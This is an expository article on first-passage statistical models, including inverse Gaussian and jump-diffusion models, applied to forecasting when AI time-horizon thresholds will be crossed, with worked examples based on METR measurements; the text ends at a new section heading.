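# Statistical models for forecasting when AI capability thresholds will be crossed

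## Thresholds, trends and crossing dates

A crossing-date forecast estimates when a measured quantity will first reach a stated level, called the threshold. In work on AI progress, the quantity may be the length of task a system can complete, the computing power used to train it, or a score that combines many tests. The forecaster assumes that the quantity rises at some average rate, with random disturbances, and estimates the first-passage time, which is the time from the start date until the quantity first reaches the threshold. Adding this to the start date gives the crossing date. Because the disturbances are random, the forecast is a probability distribution over dates, with, for example, a 10% chance of a crossing by 2027, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2035.

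*Preface* (2020), the introduction to a collection of work on first-passage methods, defines a first-passage time as the first moment at which a process exceeds a prescribed level. This definition applies whether progress is steady, speeds up or stalls. A fixed rate is assumed only if the forecaster chooses a process that has one to represent AI progress. A standing objection to these forecasts, that AI progress has no fixed rate and past trends are therefore a poor guide, applies to that choice. How badly a changing rate affects the forecast depends on how far it moves the crossing dates and how much probability it shifts to very early or very late ones.

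The mathematics dates from around 1900. Louis Bachelier used random paths to study speculation in 1900, and in 1903 Filip Lundberg studied ruin in insurance, the first moment at which a company's reserves run out. In physics, Marian Smoluchowski studied when two diffusing particles first meet. *Preface* credits him with the first systematic derivation of the survival probability, the chance that the crossing has not yet happened. *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis* (Lee and Whitmore, 2006) reviews the later use of these models in the statistics of the time until deaths, failures and other events. A patient's health, for instance, is modelled as a path, often a hidden one, and death is the moment it first touches a boundary. Another example is a 1972 model of industrial strikes, in which the path is the distance between the positions of management and labour and the strike ends when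 that distance hits zero. In most AI forecasts, the path instead rises to its boundary.

### The logarithmic scale and a running example

The example used here is the 50% time horizon, a measure published by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put it at 2 seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and at 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. On an ordinary chart, nearly all the earlier systems would sit near the bottom. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 2 seconds to 4 is as tall as the step from 1 hour to 2, and a quantity that doubles at regular intervals follows a straight line. The distance from GPT-2 to o3 is a little under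 12 doublings. The scale also suits the disturbances, because a 20% surprise is the same size at any level.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon need not be equally hard to achieve, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how human time converts into difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. The line on the chart can be steady when progress is uneven, and vice versa.

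The running example starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the model's horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes, rounded here to 12 hours. The threshold is 167 hours, about one working month. To reach it, the horizon must grow by a factor of 13.9 (167/12), which is about 3.8 doublings (2^3.8 ≈ 13.9).

This illustration is dated to its starting point and is not a current forecast. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In February 2026 no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so METR could not test most of the range up to 167 hours. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026).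 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks.

A threshold is a number on the measured scale that usually stands in for an event people care about more, so a forecast can get the number's crossing date right and still be wrong about the event. Kwa and colleagues chose a one-month horizon as their threshold for two reasons. First, on an argument they take from the researcher Richard Ngo, an AI that beat most knowledgeable people at month-long tasks would also surpass them at writing large applications or founding companies. Second, a month is roughly how long a new employee takes to learn the context of the job and start being useful. But their tasks cover only software and research, and they point out that a one-month horizon on software is weaker than one-month general intelligence.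 METR (2026) explains in a separate note on the measure's limitations that the horizon describes how much human labour the system can replace at a 50% success rate, and that the system itself usually works much faster. A one-month horizon, or 167 hours of work, therefore does not mean that the system can run alone for a month.

### Levels on a date and dates for a level

A forecast might simulate a few thousand possible capability paths starting in February 2026. Forecasters who want a crossing date need the date when each path first reaches the threshold. An easy mistake is to infer the crossing date from the spread of levels across paths on a single date.

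A toy example shows the difference. A quantity starts one doubling below its threshold, and each quarter it either doubles or halves, with equal probability. Over three quarters, it can follow eight equally likely paths. The table gives the levels along each path in doublings from the start, so the threshold is at 1.

| Moves | After quarter 1 | After quarter 2 | After quarter 3 | At or above the threshold at the end | Has crossed by the end |
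|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up, up, up | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes | yes |
| up, up, down | 1 | 2 | 1 | yes | yes |
| up, down, up | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| down, up, up | −1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| up, down, down | 1 | 0 | −1 | no | yes |
| down, up, down | −1 | 0 | −1 | no | no |
| down, down, up | −1 | −2 | −1 | no | no |
| down, down, down | −1 | −2 | −3 | no | no |

Four of the eight paths end at or above the threshold, a chance of 50%, but five cross it at some point, a chance of 62.5%. The fifth path goes up, down, down, so it reaches the threshold in the first quarter and then falls back below it.

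A capability frontier is the best result that any system has reached so far, so a weak new model cannot lower it. For a path that never falls, the chance of being above the line on a given date equals the chance of having crossed it by then. Lee and Whitmore use this identity for the gamma process, a random process whose steps all go one way. Many forecasts use a random walk because its mathematics is simple, but a random walk can fall. Treating the highest point the walk has reached as the frontier fixes this. In the toy case, the record for up, down, down stays at 1, and counting records again gives a five in eight chance of crossing. A forecaster who uses the walk's current position instead, and reports the chance that it is above the line on a given date, will understate the chance that the crossing has happened.

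### What makes the date uncertain

Drift is the average rate at which the logarithm of the quantity rises. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, which is a drift of 1.7 doublings a year. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot, or three doublings a year. Without randomness, the running example reaches its threshold after 3.8 doubling times, which is in May 2027 if the quantity doubles every four months and in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven.

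Process noise is random variation in progress itself. If a large training run fails, for example, the next model may arrive late and weaker than planned. Later work starts from that lower level, so the loss persists until good luck offsets it. These shocks accumulate but partly cancel, so the spread of an ordinary random walk grows with the square root of time. If one year's noise has a standard deviation of one doubling, four years' noise has a standard deviation of two. With that noise and a drift of three doublings a year, both assumed for illustration, the walk in the running example has a 21% chance of being at 167 hours or more in February 2027 and a 25% chance of having crossed that level at some point by then. The second figure comes from the inverse Gaussian distribution, which is exact for constant drift and noise.

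Measurement error is the gap between the true level and its estimate. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, as Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. That interval is 3.7 doublings wide, almost as wide as the distance to the threshold. At four months per doubling, the wait would be 20 months if the true level were 5 hours and 5 months if it were 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis also affect the estimate. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for the same model from 12 hours to just over 7.

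Measurement error does not accumulate over time as process noise does. If METR's tasks make every system look twice as capable as it is, the trend line is one doubling too high throughout, but its slope is correct. For a similar reason, Kwa and colleagues say they trust the slope of their trend more than the horizon of any single model, since the errors are largely shared between models. A forecaster who mistakes scatter in the measurements for process noise will let it accumulate year after year and produce a distribution that is too wide. Forecasters who track records face the opposite problem, because a lucky overestimate sets a record that later and better measurements of weaker systems do not remove.

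Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the true drift, noise or threshold. In the running example, changing the doubling time from four months to seven moves the noise-free date by almost a year. Over long waits, parameter uncertainty matters more than process noise, because an error in the drift grows in proportion to time, while noise grows only with the square root of time. If the drift is off by half a doubling a year, the resulting error after one year is half a doubling, while the noise above has a standard deviation of one doubling. After ten years, the error is five doublings and the standard deviation is about three.

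### Medians, means and tails

The median crossing date is the date by which half the paths have crossed, and the mean is the average crossing date over all paths. If five paths take 1, 1, 2, 3 and 30 years, the median wait is 2 years and the mean is 7.4. The 30-year path accounts for most of the mean and is in the right tail, the part of the distribution that covers very late crossings.

How fast the right tail of a forecast shrinks depends on the process. In an exponential tail, the chance that the threshold is still uncrossed falls by a constant factor per unit of time. If that chance is 10% after ten years and halves every year from then on, it is about 0.01% after twenty. In a power-law tail, the chance falls only as a power of time. If it is proportional to 1/t, the same 10% after ten years becomes 5% after twenty and 1% after a century. Two forecasts can therefore agree on every percentile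 up to the ninetieth and still differ by a factor of 500 in the chance that the threshold is uncrossed after twenty years.

The mean wait for a crossing can be infinite. The mean equals the chance of waiting longer than t, added up over all t, and that sum grows without limit if the chance falls as 1/t. The standard example of an infinite mean is a random walk with no drift. According to *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025), the probability density of its crossing times falls as time to the power −3/2. The chance of still waiting therefore falls as one over the square root of time, so the wait must become four times as long for that chance to halve. The walk is certain to cross any threshold eventually, but its mean wait is infinite, so the median is the usable summary. *Preface* also reports an infinite mean for Smoluchowski's particles and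 concludes that averages are not always informative about first-passage times.

Some models allow for the possibility that a threshold is never crossed. Lee and Whitmore compare this to a cure in medicine, since some patients never relapse, just as some share prices never reach $100. For a random walk that starts a distance x₀ from its boundary and drifts away from it at an average rate of μ per year, with yearly noise of standard deviation σ, they give the chance of ever reaching the boundary as exp(−2x₀μ/σ²). For example, a quantity that starts one doubling below its threshold and loses half a doubling a year on average, with yearly noise of one doubling, has a 37% chance of ever crossing. Because fewer than half the paths cross, there is no median crossing date. An AI frontier does not decline like this, but it could level off below the threshold, and a forecast that assigns all its probability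 to crossing dates leaves out that possibility.

The tails of a forecast matter most to people who have to be ready before a threshold is crossed. Anthropic has set itself such a threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where the company's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring what happens inside its own AI development. METR estimated that, in October 2026, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from the company's use of its own AI. The range is wide enough that Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold.

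In the running example, with a drift of three doublings a year and noise of one, the median wait is a little over fourteen months. A team that started in February 2026 and needed a year to build its safeguards would seem to have enough time if it planned around the median, but it would still have a one in four chance of finishing too late. The right tail of the distribution affects the budget. If a precaution costs a fixed sum for every year until the crossing, its expected cost is that sum times the mean wait, which is infinite under a 1/t tail.

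## The inverse Gaussian model with constant drift and noise

The simplest random model of a crossing date keeps the drift and the noise constant. It treats the logarithm of the measured quantity as a Brownian motion with drift, which is the limit of a random walk as its steps become very small and very frequent. Over t years the path rises by μt doublings on average, with a Gaussian (bell-curve) error whose standard deviation is σ√t doublings, and the random changes in one period are independent of those in the next. If the threshold is a doublings above the starting level, then μ, σ and a determine the whole distribution of crossing dates, which is called the inverse Gaussian distribution.

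Without noise, the wait is a/μ. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) dates artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a similar noise-free path, except that its path slows as it nears a ceiling. AGI arrives when the path first reaches a set level. In the paper's reference case, this happens at time 1/r, where r is the baseline rate of progress, and superintelligence follows at 4/r. Adding noise would turn each of these single dates into a distribution.

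### Deriving the distribution by reflection

Take a path with no drift. Once it reaches the threshold, it is equally likely to be above or below that level at any later time, because every continuation has a mirror image that is just as probable. So half the paths that have crossed by time t are above the threshold at t and half are below it. Every path that is above the threshold at t must have crossed, so the chance of having crossed is twice the chance of being above:

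P(crossed by t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(a/(σ√t))]

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. *Brownian Motion with a Pulse* (2024), a guide for biostatisticians, proves this reflection principle from the fact that after a Brownian path crosses the threshold, it continues as a new Brownian path that doesn't depend on its past.

The earlier toy example obeys the same rule. Reflecting the path up, down, down after its crossing in the first quarter gives up, up, up, which adds a fifth path to the four that end at or above the threshold. (A walk with whole steps can end exactly on the threshold, and such paths count only once, so the total is less than double.)

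Upward drift breaks the symmetry, because a path that has crossed the threshold is now more likely to keep rising than to fall back. The method of images, a technique from electrostatics, can account for this. *A First Look at First-Passage Processes* (Redner, 2022) describes the method for a diffusing particle without drift. It replaces the boundary with an "antiparticle" at the mirror-image position, so that the two cancel where the boundary was. For a path that starts at 0 and rises to a, the image starts at 2a. With drift, the image also needs a weight, which *First passage time statistics of Brownian motion with purely time dependent drift* (Molini, Talkner and colleagues, 2010) derives. In the notation used here, the weight is exp(2μa/σ²). It is greater than 1 when the drift is upward, because the image drifts away from the threshold while the real path drifts towards it.

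Subtracting the weighted image from the free path leaves the probability of paths that have not yet crossed. Adding that up over all levels below a gives the chance of still waiting, and one minus that chance is the cumulative formula:

F(t) = Φ((μt − a)/(σ√t)) + exp(2μa/σ²) × Φ(−(μt + a)/(σ√t))

The first term is the chance that the path is above the threshold at time t, and the second adds the paths that crossed and fell back. In the running example, a is 3.8 doublings, μ is 3 doublings a year and σ is an assumed 1 doubling per square-root year. After one year the terms are 21.2% and 4.2%, which add up to the 25% given earlier. The rate of change of F is the density, which measures how likely a crossing is around each date:

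f(t) = a/(σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−(a − μt)²/(2σ²t))

Lee and Whitmore print both formulas for a path that falls to a boundary at zero, so their μ has the opposite sign.

The method works because one constant weight cancels the path at the threshold at every moment. Molini and colleagues show that this requires the drift and the variance σ² to stay in a fixed ratio. If the drift changes on its own, as it may have done in AI, there is generally no closed formula, but forecasters can still simulate the crossing dates.

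### The mean, the spread and the late tail

The mean wait is a/μ. A Brownian path has no jumps, so it has risen by exactly a doublings when it crosses the threshold. It rises by μ doublings on average for each year of waiting, so μ times the mean wait equals a. In the running example, the mean wait is 3.8/3, or 1.27 years, the same as the wait without noise.

The variance of the wait is aσ²/μ³. The running example shows where this comes from. Over 1.27 years, the noise reaches a standard deviation of 1.13 doublings. At 3 doublings a year, a path that is 1.13 doublings behind schedule needs about 0.375 years, or four and a half months, to catch up, and this is the standard deviation of the crossing date. *Two stochastic versions of the Arps curve decline* (2024), on a curve that oil engineers use for falling output, gives the same mean and variance for the case σ = 1.

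The median has no such formula, so a forecaster has to find the t at which F(t) reaches 50%. Giner and Smyth (2016), in their paper on the software package *statmod*, show that Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated correction, always converges on the answer if it starts from the peak of the density. The calculation needs some care with rounding. In the running example, exp(2μa/σ²) is nearly eight billion and multiplies a probability of a few parts in a trillion. The peak is at 1.11 years, the median at 1.21 and the mean at 1.27, in that order because the distribution has a longer tail on the late side.

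If a path still hasn't crossed the threshold after a long time t, the noise must have cancelled nearly all the drift by adding up to about −μt, even though its standard deviation is only σ√t. The Gaussian probability of this shrinks as exp(−μ²t/2σ²), so the right tail is exponential, with a rate of μ²/2σ² per year. At μ = 3 and σ = 1, the rate is 4.5, and in the far tail the probability of not having crossed falls by a factor of about 90 each year. It falls a little more slowly at first, from 4.3% after two years to 0.08% after three and 0.001% after four.

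Those last figures are suspect. Putting the chance that the threshold will still be uncrossed in February 2030 at one in 100,000 amounts to claiming to know that nothing will interrupt AI progress for four years. The probability is this small because the model treats μ and σ as known exactly. Allowing for an unknown drift, as Farmer and Lafond do, thickens the tail.

### Which input moves which date

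The table gives crossing dates for the running example, then with the noise doubled, and then with the drift halved. A drift of 1.5 doublings a year means one doubling every eight months, slightly slower than the seven-month trend that Kwa and colleagues found. The brackets give the wait in years from early February 2026.

| Inputs | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 3, σ = 1 | November 2026 (0.75) | April 2027 (1.21) | January 2028 (1.96) | June 2028 (2.38) |
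| μ = 3, σ = 2 | July 2026 (0.44) | March 2027 (1.08) | October 2028 (2.72) | December 2029 (3.88) |
| μ = 1.5, σ = 1 | April 2027 (1.21) | June 2028 (2.33) | August 2030 (4.55) | January 2032 (5.92) |

Doubling the noise moves the median crossing date only about seven weeks earlier and leaves the mean at 1.27 years. With more noise, some paths cross the threshold very early and others very late, and the late crossings offset the early ones in the mean. The gap between the 5% and 95% dates nearly doubles, from 14 months to 27.

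Halving the drift moves every date later. The median slips by more than thirteen months, and the slower path has only a 5% chance of crossing by the faster path's median date. Drift affects the tails as well as the median. Halving it pushes the 99% date back by three and a half years, while doubling the noise pushes it back by a year and a half. More noise brings the 5% date forward, whereas a slower drift pushes it back.

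Each change cuts the tail rate μ²/2σ² by a factor of four, to 1.125 a year, so in the far tail the chance that the path has not yet crossed the threshold falls by a factor of only about three a year. But the slow path enters that tail later, so after five years this chance is 3.0%, compared with 0.2% for the noisy path.

Giner and Smyth note that the skewness of an inverse Gaussian distribution depends only on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. The square of that ratio is σ²/(aμ), so more distant thresholds have distributions that are narrower relative to their means, because lucky and unlucky stretches have more time to cancel. Each extra doubling needed to reach the threshold adds 1/μ years to the mean, which is four months at the faster drift and eight at the slower.

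A forecaster can also get the drift wrong by using the growth rate of the average level, when the model needs the average growth of the logarithm. Across many possible paths from the same start, the logarithm of the average level grows faster than the average logarithm, because the few highest paths dominate the average level. *Brownian Motion with a Pulse* gives the gap as σ²/2 in natural logarithms. With σ at one doubling, the gap is 0.35 doublings a year. Using a drift of 3.35 doublings a year instead of 3 would shorten the mean wait from 15.2 months to 13.6.

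### When the drift is zero or negative

If progress stalls, so that the drift μ is zero, the cumulative formula reduces to the doubled probability from the reflection argument. As already described for a walk with no drift, the threshold is certain to be crossed eventually, but the mean wait is infinite, and the probability of not having crossed by time t falls as t^(−1/2) for large t.

Redner adds that the typical time to reach the boundary is still finite. In the units used here, the median is about 2.2a²/σ², which in the running example is a wait of 32 years, ending in late 2057. The chance that the threshold is still uncrossed is 30% after a century, 15% after four centuries and 10% after a thousand years. Doubling the distance multiplies the median by four. Doubling σ divides it by four, whereas when the drift was strong it changed the median by seven weeks.

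Small positive drifts fall between these cases. The probability that the threshold has not yet been crossed follows the power law at first and decays exponentially only once the accumulated drift outgrows the noise, after a time on the order of 2σ²/μ². With a drift of 0.1 doublings a year and σ = 1, that takes about 200 years. The mean wait at this drift is finite, at 38 years, but a forecast over any practical period has a power-law tail. With a drift of three doublings a year, the change to exponential decay comes in under three months, so the power-law period is too short to see.

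With a negative drift, the chance of ever crossing is exp(−2|μ|a/σ²). In the running example with σ = 1, this is 47% if the level falls by 0.1 doublings a year and 2% if it falls by 0.5. A median crossing date exists only if the level falls by less than about 0.09 doublings a year. More noise makes crossing more likely. If the level falls by 0.5 doublings a year, raising σ from 1 to 2 increases the chance of ever crossing from 2% to 39%.

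The formula can be applied to AI if the path represents the current state of the art and its running maximum represents the frontier. With negative drift, the maximum rises for a while and then stops for good. The formula gives the probability that the maximum ever reaches a, for every a, so it also determines the distribution of the final maximum, which is exponential with mean σ²/(2|μ|). If σ = 1 and the drift is −0.5 doublings a year, the frontier gains one more doubling on average and then levels off. A model with constant drift and noise can therefore describe a plateau of unknown height if the forecaster allows negative drift.

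When the drift is negative, the paths that still cross the threshold have the same distribution of crossing times as they would if the drift were equally strong upward, so their timing does not reveal the drift's direction. *First-passage time of a Brownian motion* (2023) also constructs other random processes whose crossing times follow the same density. Even a long list of crossing dates that fitted the curve perfectly would therefore not establish that a Brownian motion with upward drift had produced them. In AI, each threshold has only one crossing date anyway, so the case for the model has to come from how the path itself behaves.

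### Gaussian steps, falling paths and jumps

The assumption of Gaussian steps is not very restrictive. *Brownian Motion with a Pulse* describes Donsker's theorem, under which the running total of many independent shocks from the same finite-variance distribution approaches a Brownian motion, whatever the distribution's shape. If a year's progress in AI is the sum of hundreds of small improvements in data, code and hardware, the shape of their distribution hardly matters.

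The independence assumption matters more. A laboratory that has a good month because it hired well or bought more chips will probably have a good next month too. If the correlation between one month's surprise and the next is one half, and halves with each further month, the spread over long periods is about 1.7 times as wide as it would be if the months were independent. A forecaster who estimated σ from monthly changes and assumed independence would therefore make both tails too thin.

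The model's path also has to fall at times, since *Brownian Motion with a Pulse* proves that no Brownian path rises throughout an interval, however short. This has little effect on crossing dates, because the path and its running maximum first reach the threshold at the same time. As a check, Lee and Whitmore's gamma process, which can only rise, gives waits of 0.74, 1.30, 1.97 and 2.27 years at the four percentiles in the table, using the same drift of 3 and yearly variance of 1. Each is within six weeks of the Brownian figure.

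The assumption that capability never jumps is harder to defend. The AI frontier advances when a developer releases a better model, so it rises in steps, some of them large. A Brownian path cannot jump, and it is very unlikely to move far in a short time, because thousands of tiny random steps would have to go mostly in the same direction.

In a second toy model, all the noise comes from jumps. Progress runs at a steady 2.5 doublings a year, and on average once every two years a breakthrough instantly raises the level. The jump sizes are exponentially distributed with a mean of one doubling. The average growth is still 3 doublings a year and the yearly variance is still 1, so the forecaster's summary statistics would look the same as before, but the early crossings differ.

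| Wait | Chance of having crossed, Brownian path | Chance of having crossed, path with jumps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | one in a billion | 0.6% |
| 6 months | 0.08% | 2.3% |
| 9 months | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The two models are close by nine months and differ mostly at very early dates. A single large jump is enough to cross early, and its probability falls far more slowly with distance to the threshold than the probability of a long run of small lucky steps. The toy model can't inform estimates of the late tail, because it leaves out bad luck and every path crosses by August 2027.

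A jump can also carry the path past the threshold, and the distance beyond it is the overshoot. For upward jumps with an exponential distribution, *First Passage through a Continuous Barrier* (2026) proves that the overshoot has the same distribution as the jumps, however far below the threshold the path was before the jump. In the toy model, a path that jumps across 167 hours lands one doubling above it on average and has a 37% chance of landing above 334 hours. In that case, a developer with one set of safeguards to complete at 167 hours and another at 334 would have no time between the two. The paper adds that with other jump-size distributions, the overshoot usually depends on where the path was before the jump.

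The earlier derivation of the mean wait, a/μ, assumed that the path is exactly at the threshold when it crosses. If the path jumps past the threshold, the mean wait becomes (a + average overshoot)/μ. With drift and variance held equal, jumps make very early crossings more likely but also lengthen the average wait.

A forecasting model can include jumps and still allow exact calculation. The economist Steven Kou devised a model for finance that combines a Brownian path with upward and downward jumps of exponentially distributed size, so it can represent both breakthroughs and failed training runs. *Efficient computation of first passage times in Kou's jump-diffusion model* (2016) describes it as one of the few processes with jumps in both directions whose crossing probabilities have an analytic solution, and cuts the time for one of the calculations from minutes to milliseconds. *Two-sided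 boundary functionals for Kou process* (2013) separates paths that land exactly on the threshold from those that jump over it. When a path jumps over the threshold, the size of the overshoot is independent of the crossing date. For AI, the frequency and size of large jumps are hard to estimate because such jumps are rare and the record covers only a few years.

### How measurement error inflates the noise

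σ can be estimated from the variance of the changes between successive measurements, but measurement error inflates the estimate because each change includes the errors of both measurements. If the errors are independent with standard deviation τ, and the measurements are Δ years apart, dividing the variance of the changes by Δ gives an estimate of σ² + 2τ²/Δ instead of σ².

The error term grows as the measurements get closer together. Suppose the true σ is 1, a forecaster measures the time horizon every quarter, and each measurement is typically off by 0.61 doublings, or a factor of about 1.5. The estimated variance is then 1 + 3 = 4, so the estimate of σ is 2. All the extra width in the second row of the crossing-date table, including the 5% chance of a crossing by July 2026, could come from this mistake. With one measurement a year, the estimate would be 1.3.

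Financial statisticians had the same problem when they began recording share prices every second, because small distortions in trading make recorded prices jitter around their true values. *Analysis of Realized Volatility in Two Trading Sessions* (2013) plots the measured variance of shares in the Japanese company Mitsubishi against the sampling interval Δ. The points fit the curve a₀(1 + a₁/Δ), which has the same form as the expression above, with a₀ as the true variance. *High frequency market microstructure noise estimates and liquidity measures* (2009) reports that at the highest frequencies the errors swamp the real price movements. A common remedy is to sample less often. Sampling every five minutes instead of every second cuts a trading day from 23,400 observations to 78, and the total error in the day's variance falls in the same proportion. The 2009 paper instead recommends combining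 a fast and a slow sampling rate to estimate the error and subtract it.

For AI, much of the measurement error may not inflate σ, because the shared errors that Kwa and colleagues describe cancel when one measurement is subtracted from the next. Only errors specific to each model inflate it. A forecaster can look for these in successive changes, since an overestimate produces a large apparent gain followed by a small one or a loss. In the quarterly example, successive changes would have a correlation of about −0.4, compared with zero under the Brownian model.

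Ecologists who estimate the risk that animal populations will fall below critical levels often use a state-space model to separate process noise from observation error. One equation describes the true level, which changes by drift plus process noise, and another describes the observation, which is the true level plus an error. *Rare and common vertebrates span a wide spectrum of population trends* fits such a model to animal populations and finds trends similar to those from ordinary straight-line fits. This suggests that a forecaster who ignores the distinction may still get a reasonable estimate of drift, even if the estimate of σ is poor.

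Separating process noise from measurement error requires enough data, however. *Phenology‐informed decline risk of estuarine fishes and their prey* used a model without measurement error for all its species because the fuller model would not converge for some of them, and it notes that its estimates of process noise may be too large as a result. Its overall patterns were mostly unchanged in checks with the fuller model. Records of AI progress are also short, so forecasters will be tempted to make the same compromise.

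The forecast should still include measurement error, but only once, as uncertainty about the starting level. With a drift of three doublings a year, an error of 0.61 doublings in the starting level moves the crossing date by 0.61/3 of a year, or about two and a half months, however far off the threshold is. In the running example, this error and the true process noise together give the wait a standard deviation of 0.43 years. Mistaking the measurement error for process noise raises that to 0.75 years.

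## Farmer and Lafond's random walk and the cost of a short record

A forecaster has to estimate the inverse Gaussian formula's drift and noise level from past data. A short record gives poor estimates, so the forecast should be wider than the formula implies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much wider and tested the answer on the cost histories of 53 technologies.

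Their model is a random walk in the logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year the log cost y changes by a constant drift μ, which is negative if the technology is improving, plus a random shock n with standard deviation σ:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Earlier work mostly fitted a straight line to the log cost and treated deviations from it as temporary, so a technology whose cost was above the line one year was expected to return to it the next. In the random walk, shocks are permanent, so each forecast starts from the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk gives more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

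Farmer and Lafond also consider a version with correlated noise, in which each year's change includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. If θ is 0.63, for example, changes in neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.45, and changes further apart have none. Some correlation is likely because many of the data are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk makes successive changes positively correlated.

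### The variance of a forecast from m steps

Suppose the shocks are independent and the forecaster has observed m yearly changes. The estimated drift is their average, which is just the last log cost minus the first, divided by m. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster multiplies the estimated drift by τ and adds it to the latest log cost. This forecast can be wrong in two ways:

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next τ shocks

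The estimated drift is an average of m changes that each have variance σ², so its own variance is σ²/m. Multiplying by τ turns this into σ²τ²/m. The future shocks add σ²τ. Because the first part depends only on past shocks and the second only on future ones, the variances add up:

variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks and error in the estimated drift contribute equally to the variance of the forecast error when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. With five observed annual changes and a horizon of 20 years, the shocks contribute 20σ² and the error in the drift contributes 80σ².

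The drift estimate depends only on the first and last values in the record, so quarterly data make it no more precise than annual data over the same period, despite giving four times as many changes. Only a longer record makes the drift more certain, which is a problem if the trend may have changed. In the running example, where the mean wait is 1.27 years, uncertainty about the drift accounts for about 17% of the forecast variance with a six-year record. If a forecaster suspects a recent break and keeps only the last two years, that share rises to 39%.

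The forecaster doesn't know σ either and has to estimate it from the same m changes. If those changes happen to be unusually similar, the estimate is too low and the forecast looks more precise than it is. Dividing a Gaussian error by such an estimate gives a Student distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has thicker tails than a Gaussian. With five changes, a 95% interval has to extend 2.8 estimated standard deviations to each side instead of 2.0. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated variance, also grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five changes and 1.15 for sixteen.

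### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from a Santa Fe Institute database that includes transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. Many of the series have only 15 or 20 yearly values. The researchers began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. For each technology and each possible starting year, they fitted the model to the five latest yearly changes and forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

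The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year and the cost of milk by 2%, so the raw errors aren't comparable. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's estimated noise and by the growth in error that the model predicts for the forecast's horizon. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should follow the same Student distribution for all technologies and horizons. Because the forecasts overlap in time, their errors are correlated and standard tests don't apply. Farmer and Lafond instead simulated thousands of datasets from the model, ran the same hindcasts on them and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

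The squared errors grew with the horizon τ roughly as τ + τ²/m. The model with independent noise predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, and the test decisively rejected it. With correlated noise (θ = 0.63), the predictions matched at nearly every horizon, and the rescaled errors were consistent with the Student distribution. Over long horizons, this correlation multiplies the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or about 1.9.

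Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, using 33 yearly changes, an average price fall of about 10% a year and yearly noise of 15%. With the same figures, treating the drift as known and the noise as independent rather than correlated would have given about 0.3%.

The value of 0.63 needs some caution because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the size of the errors. When they estimated θ separately for each technology, the weighted average was only 0.25, which the test rejected. Something other than correlation between neighbouring years, such as a drift that changes over time, may therefore be inflating the errors.

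Farmer and Lafond also varied the length of the record to test whether the drift changes. Forecast errors fell as the record grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, roughly as they would under constant drift. If drifts changed often, old data would mislead and short records might give better forecasts. Several of the series contain structural breaks, and the hindcasts include the errors these cause. These changes in growth rate widened the forecast distribution, but Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible.

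The evidence is weaker for very slow progress. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by testing for improvement over the whole record, including the years they later forecast. A technology that improved for a while and then stalled was more likely to fail that test, so the hindcasts probably understate the chance of a stall. Even among the selected technologies, progress tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though few of the series were long enough to test this.

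Their data also offer a rough check on the noise in the running example. Technologies that improved faster were noisier, and Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this pattern. Extended to a drift of three doublings a year, the curves give yearly noise of 1.2 or 2.3 doublings, compared with the one doubling assumed so far. That drift is about two and a half times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the data, so the check suggests only that one doubling is not obviously too much.

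### Replacing time with cumulative production

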